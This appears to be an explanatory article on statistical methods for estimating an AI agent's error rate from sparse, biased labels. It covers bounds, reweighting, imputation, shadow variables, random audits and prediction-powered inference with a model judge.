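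According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used such bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so wide. But even wide bounds can settle some questions. If a vendor advertises an error rate below 1%, this log disproves the claim, since people have already found errors in 1.2% of its actions.

We can narrow the range a great deal by assuming only that errors are at least as likely as successes to get a label. The true error rate then can't exceed the rate among labelled actions, so it lies between 1.2% and 20%. This assumption is easy to believe when most labels come from complaints, but would be less so if the software automatically confirmed many successes.

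### Reweighting by task type

Complex tasks make up 40% of the actions but 47.5% of the labelled ones. Weighting each type by its share of all actions, as in the refund example, gives:

error rate = 60% × 18 / 315 + 40% × 102 / 285 = 60% × 5.7% + 40% × 35.8% = 17.7%

This is only slightly better than 20%. The formula assumes that labels are missing at random within each task type. In this log, an error is six times as likely to get a label as a success of the same type, so the estimated error rate for each type is far too high. Splitting the log further, by customer or time of day, would leave the same problem in every group.

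The 17.7% is an upper limit on the true error rate if, within each task type, errors are at least as likely as successes to get a label.

An owner can't tell from the data alone whether the assumption holds. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, stress that the choice must rest on knowledge of how the data came to be missing. For an agent's log, that means finding out who creates the labels and why. Reweighting is right if staff pick actions to review by task type, but not if the labels come from customers who write in when something breaks.

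### Filling in the missing labels

An owner can fill in the missing labels by multiple imputation instead of giving the labelled actions more weight. This means drawing each missing label at random from its estimated probability many times, which also gives a range of plausible results.

Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, applied this to programs that sort cases into two classes. For each of six public datasets, on subjects such as bank marketing, credit and diabetes, they trained a classifier, hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the test labels, and tried to recover the scores that the full set of labels would have given. They calibrated the classifier's predicted probabilities so that, for example, about 20% of the cases given a probability of 20% turn out positive, then used those probabilities to fill in the hidden labels.

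These were the average errors, in percentage points, when they hid 30% of the labels completely at random:

| Measure | Using only the visible labels | Imputing with calibrated probabilities | Imputing with a probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 10.3 |

Accurate probabilities improved the estimates slightly, but inaccurate ones made them much worse. Dervovic and Cashmore also found that Manski-style bounds were too loose to be useful, even with this many labels.

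They then chose the hidden labels so that from 10% to 90% of them were positive, which made the labels missing not at random. All the methods did worse. Imputation generally still did better than using only the visible labels, but it did worse on recall. When few of the hidden labels were positive, the calibrated probabilities were too high because the calibration did not account for how the labels were selected. Dervovic and Cashmore recommend testing the method on one's own problem before relying on it.

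The owner of the agent log is in a much worse position than Dervovic and Cashmore, who had complete labels for training and calibration and never hid more than 30% of the test labels. The owner is missing 94% of the labels and can learn only from the skewed ones that remain. Using those, the owner would fill in errors for 5.7% of the unlabelled simple actions and 35.8% of the complex ones. The overall error rate is then 17.7%, the same as with reweighting. Repeated draws with those probabilities range only from about 17% to 18%, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

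### Assuming a labelling ratio

An owner who is willing to assume a labelling ratio can divide the labelled odds of error, 1 to 4, by that ratio to get the true odds. A sensitivity analysis repeats this for several ratios:

| Assumed ratio | Share of errors labelled | Share of successes labelled | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 30% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 12 | 59% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

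The correct ratio gives the correct answer, but the log isn't enough to determine that ratio. It does rule out ratios above about 20.6, because people would have to label more than 100% of the errors. The owner can use the second column to help choose a ratio. For example, someone who doubts that customers notice and report 59% of the agent's errors should also doubt the 2.0% estimate.

Working backwards from a decision can be more useful. Suppose the company will expand the agent's duties only if its error rate is below 5%. The rate is that low only if errors are more than 4.75 times as likely as successes to get a label. The company can then debate whether they are, which is a narrower question than what the error rate is.

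The ratio could come from a previous audit, but it goes out of date when reporting changes. In the earlier example, a new button doubled the labelled errors to 240, although the agent was no worse than before. Dividing the new odds by the old ratio of 6 would give an error rate of 7.7%.

Comparing simple and complex tasks is safer than estimating the error rate of either, because the labelling bias cancels out if people notice errors equally well in both. The labelled odds of error are 18 to 297 for simple tasks and 102 to 183 for complex ones, so they are 9.2 times as high for complex tasks. The true odds, 60 to 5,940 and 340 to 3,660, also differ by a factor of 9.2. The owner can therefore learn how much riskier complex tasks are without knowing the true error rate of either kind.

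### Task type as a shadow variable

Extending that proviso makes it possible to find the ratio itself. A shadow variable is recorded for every action and predicts the outcome, but among actions with the same outcome, it is unrelated to whether an action gets a label. Task type is a shadow variable in this log because complex tasks go wrong more often, but people label 30% of errors and 5% of successes whatever the task.

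Let a be the labelling probability of errors and b that of successes. If people labelled 18 errors in simple tasks, there must be about 18 / a errors in total, and likewise 297 / b successes. Together they have to make up all 6,000 simple actions. The same reasoning for complex tasks gives a second equation:

18 / a + 297 / b = 6,000

102 / a + 183 / b = 4,000

The solution is a = 30% and b = 5%. The 120 labelled errors therefore represent 400 errors in total, and the error rate is 4.0%. This is the first method to recover the true rate without guessing the ratio or adding new labels. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) confirms that a shadow variable with two values is enough when the outcome also has two values.

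Small departures from the assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. If users confirm only 3% of the successes in complex tasks, perhaps because they are less sure the work is right, the log holds 110 labelled complex successes instead of 183. The same equations then give an error rate of about 22%.

This jump happens because the method relies on the difference in labelling rates between simple and complex actions. In the original log, 5.3% of simple actions and 7.1% of complex ones have a label. If complex actions include more errors and are also labelled more often, errors must be more likely than successes to get a label. With only 110 confirmed successes, the share of complex actions with a label falls to 5.3%, the same as for simple ones. The equations then imply that errors and successes are about equally likely to get a label, so the estimate is close to the labelled-only rate.

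Chance can have a similar effect even when the assumption is exactly right. The number of confirmed successes in complex tasks would typically vary by about 13 between such logs. If it were 170 instead of 183, the estimate would be 7.4%. If it were 196, the equations would imply that people labeled 223% of the errors, which is impossible. A log 100 times as long would largely remove the effect of chance, but the estimate would still be 22% if users confirmed fewer successes in complex tasks.

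An owner with only two task types has two equations and two unknowns, a and b, so almost any pair of counts can be fitted exactly. A third task type would add an equation and allow a partial test of the assumption. If no values of a and b fit all three equations, either the assumption is false or random variation in the counts caused the mismatch.

### Later events as shadow variables

Researchers who study decision rules have looked for better shadow variables. They try to predict how well a new rule for choosing treatments or advertisements would work, using only records from an old one. Each recorded action should have a reward, a number measuring how well it turned out, but some rewards are missing. Wang and colleagues give the example of a film site whose users rate only what they enjoy. Comedies and horror films might then get equally high ratings, even if most people dislike horror.

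In their simulations, people with higher rewards were more likely to drop out of the data. Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment 250 times and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value:

| | Average error, 500 people | Coverage, 500 people | Average error, 1,000 people | Coverage, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout at random, no correction | −0.03 | 97% | −0.03 | 94% |
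| Dropout depends on the reward, no correction | −0.60 | 90% | −0.61 | 82% |
| Dropout depends on the reward, weighted | −0.02 | 98% | −0.02 | 94% |

More data made the uncorrected intervals worse because they narrowed around the wrong value. The weights in the last row come from a model of who drops out. Wang and colleagues could estimate this model because the simulation included a valid shadow variable.

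Another test used real records of patients with sepsis, about 72% of whom left intensive care or died before the 48-hour observation period ended. The correction raised the estimated value of the doctors' own treatment decisions from 2.36 to 2.38, with a confidence interval from about 1.7 to 3.0. Nobody knows the true value, so this test can't show whether the correction helped.

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the patient's later condition as the shadow variable. A patient who feels worse may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the hospital still records the next blood test. From cases with a recorded reward, the method learns a function of the patient's condition before and after treatment that gives the right reward on average. It then applies that function to cases with no recorded reward. This works if the patient's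 later condition has no separate connection with whether the reward was recorded.

In simulations with 20% to 80% of the rewards missing, the method had the smallest error of the five that Wei and colleagues compared, and its error kept falling as they added data. Methods that ignored the missing rewards levelled off at a wrong answer. The researchers then took complete records of 13,943 sepsis patients and deleted some of the rewards themselves, so they could compare each estimate with the one from the full data. Wei and colleagues report these errors:

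| Method | 20% of rewards missing | 80% of rewards missing |
|---|---|---|
| Next condition as shadow variable | 0.05 | 2.66 |
| Ignore the missing rewards | 1.59 | 9.44 |
| Fill them in from the recorded ones | 3.27 | 17.70 |

Filling in the missing rewards did more harm than ignoring them. But the test was unusually easy for the winning method. The reward was the change in an organ failure score, and the patient's recorded condition included that score, so one could almost work out the missing reward from the condition before and after treatment. Inferring a patient's answers to a skipped questionnaire from a blood test would be much harder.

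An agent's owner could try something similar with the state of the company's systems after each action. A refund to the wrong card, for instance, might lead to a second refund a few days later. But later events often cause the label. If a customer complains only when the second refund fails to arrive, that failure affects whether the error gets a label, and the assumption doesn't hold. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded influences on which rewards go missing could bias their estimates, and they propose sensitivity analysis as the next step.

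An AI's opinion of each action is another candidate. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using such measurements as weak shadow variables, which give a range instead of a single figure. A range suits an agent's log because a model that reads the log would tend to spot the same glaring errors that customers report, so its opinion would predict which actions get labelled as well as which are errors.

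### A random audit of 500 actions

All the methods so far try to get more out of the labels that people happened to provide. A random audit adds labels with a known labelling probability. Suppose auditors check 500 of the 9,400 unlabelled actions, chosen at random, and find 15 errors. Then:

error rate = (120 + 9,400 × 15 / 500) / 10,000 = 402 / 10,000 = 4.0%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 5.4%. The audit needs no assumption about why customers complain. In *Measurement with Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that choosing cases at random guarantees that the checked and unchecked ones are comparable, whereas the other methods have to assume it.

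Halving the margin of error from 1.4 points to 0.7 would take four times as many checks, or about 2,000. If auditors checked only 100 actions, they would find no errors about one time in 20, and the owner's estimate would return to 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent with a 4% error rate from one with 3%, a company would need to check about 5,300 random actions from each.

Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking risky actions more often. Suppose they check 350 unlabelled complex actions and find 22 errors, then check 150 unlabelled simple actions and find one. Each checked complex action has a weight of 3,715 / 350, or 10.6, because it represents that many unlabelled complex actions. Each checked simple action has a weight of 5,685 / 150, or 37.9. The weighted total is about 271 unlabelled errors, which puts the estimated error rate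 for the whole log at 3.9%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5.5%.

This design reduces the expected margin from 1.4 to about 1.2 points, the same as checking about 650 actions at random. But the single error in a simple task now counts as 38 errors in the estimate, so the auditors shouldn't check too few simple tasks or skip them entirely.

Corbin and colleagues used known probabilities in the same way for a program that advises doctors not to order blood tests with predictable results. If the doctors follow the advice, the easy cases never get a result, and in simulations the program's measured AUC fell up to 20% below its true value. They propose withholding the advice at random, for example in 5% of cases, and counting each of those results 20 times. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUC.

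Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of the errors they look at, they will find about 12 in 500 instead of 15, and the estimate falls to 3.5%. False alarms can matter just as much, because there are so many more correct actions. Auditors who also condemn 1% of the correct actions will report about 17 errors, which brings the estimate up to 4.4%. If the owner knows both rates, this formula corrects the audit:

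true share of errors = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (share of errors recognised − false alarm rate)

With 17 reported errors, the result is (3.4% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 3.0%, which is correct. To learn the two rates, a company needs to check some audited actions more thoroughly, including ones the auditors passed. Auditors may also need to wait, because they can't recognise some errors until the consequences appear.

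### Adding a model judge

A language model can check all 9,400 unlabelled actions for much less money than auditors can, but it makes more mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of the errors and only 2% of the correct actions. It would then flag 224 errors and 182 correct actions. Using its verdicts as labels would give an error rate of 5.3%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the audit to correct the judge. The plain version is:

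share of errors = judge's flag rate on all unlabelled actions + (error rate in the audit − judge's flag rate in the audit)

The part in brackets measures how far off the judge is on average. If the auditors are right and chose the actions at random, this correction removes the judge's bias, however bad the judge is. But it may not make the estimate more precise, as *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) notes. In this log, the correction cuts the variance of the audit's estimate by only about 13%, narrowing the margin from 1.4 to 1.3 points. If the judge flagged 3% of correct actions instead of 2%, the variance would be about 19% higher than with the audit alone.

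*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes out the formula for an average, which can be rearranged as:

share of errors = error rate in the audit + λ × (judge's flag rate on all unlabelled actions − judge's flag rate in the audit)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The best value is the covariance between the judge's flags and the true errors, divided by the variance of the flags. Here it is about 0.55, which reduces the variance by about 43% and brings the margin down to about 1.1 points. Without the judge, the auditors would have to check about 870 actions to get the same margin.

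Three possible audits of 500 actions show how the weight helps. The figures are estimates of the overall error rate, including the 120 errors already labelled:

| What the audit contains | Audit alone | Plain version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 errors, 12 of them flagged, and 10 false alarms | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 20 errors, 16 of them flagged, and 10 false alarms | 5.0% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
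| 15 errors, 12 of them flagged, and 15 false alarms | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

In the second row, the audit includes too many errors by chance. Because the judge flags an unusually large share of the audited actions, the plain version corrects almost all of the excess. In the third row, the audit has the right number of errors but too many false alarms, so the plain version makes an unnecessary correction. In both rows, the tuned version's correction is about half as large as the plain version's.

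Real judges may be much less helpful. With a judge only as accurate as the best one in Hong and colleagues' test on chat answers, the plain version would have nearly four times the variance of the audit alone, and even the best λ would reduce the audit's variance by only 7%. An owner also has to estimate λ from the audit, and an estimate based on 15 errors is rough. The guarantee that tuning never does harm applies to large samples.

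Dell and Rambachan warn that different models' biases are often correlated, so switching to another model doesn't replace the correction. They also advise keeping the labels that train a judge separate from the labels that correct it. A judge trained on the audited actions would do better on those than on the rest, so the audit would understate the judge's mistakes.

The judge can be more useful if the owner uses it to choose which actions to audit. If auditors check 100 of the 406 flagged actions and 400 of the 8,994 others, they would expect to find about 55 errors in the first group and two or three in the second. After weighting, the variance is about two-thirds lower than for a random audit of the same size, and the margin of error is about 0.8 points. That margin is only approximate, because each error found among the unflagged actions counts as more than 22 errors in the estimate.

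The money for an audit could also pay for quicker human judgments. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a moderator who has two models' assessments of a post. The moderator can either quickly judge which seems closer to the truth or carry out a full investigation. They derive how to split a fixed budget between quick comparisons and full investigations, and find that the comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. Some full investigations are always necessary, because if their share becomes negligible, the estimate no longer converges to the true value, however many comparisons the budget buys.
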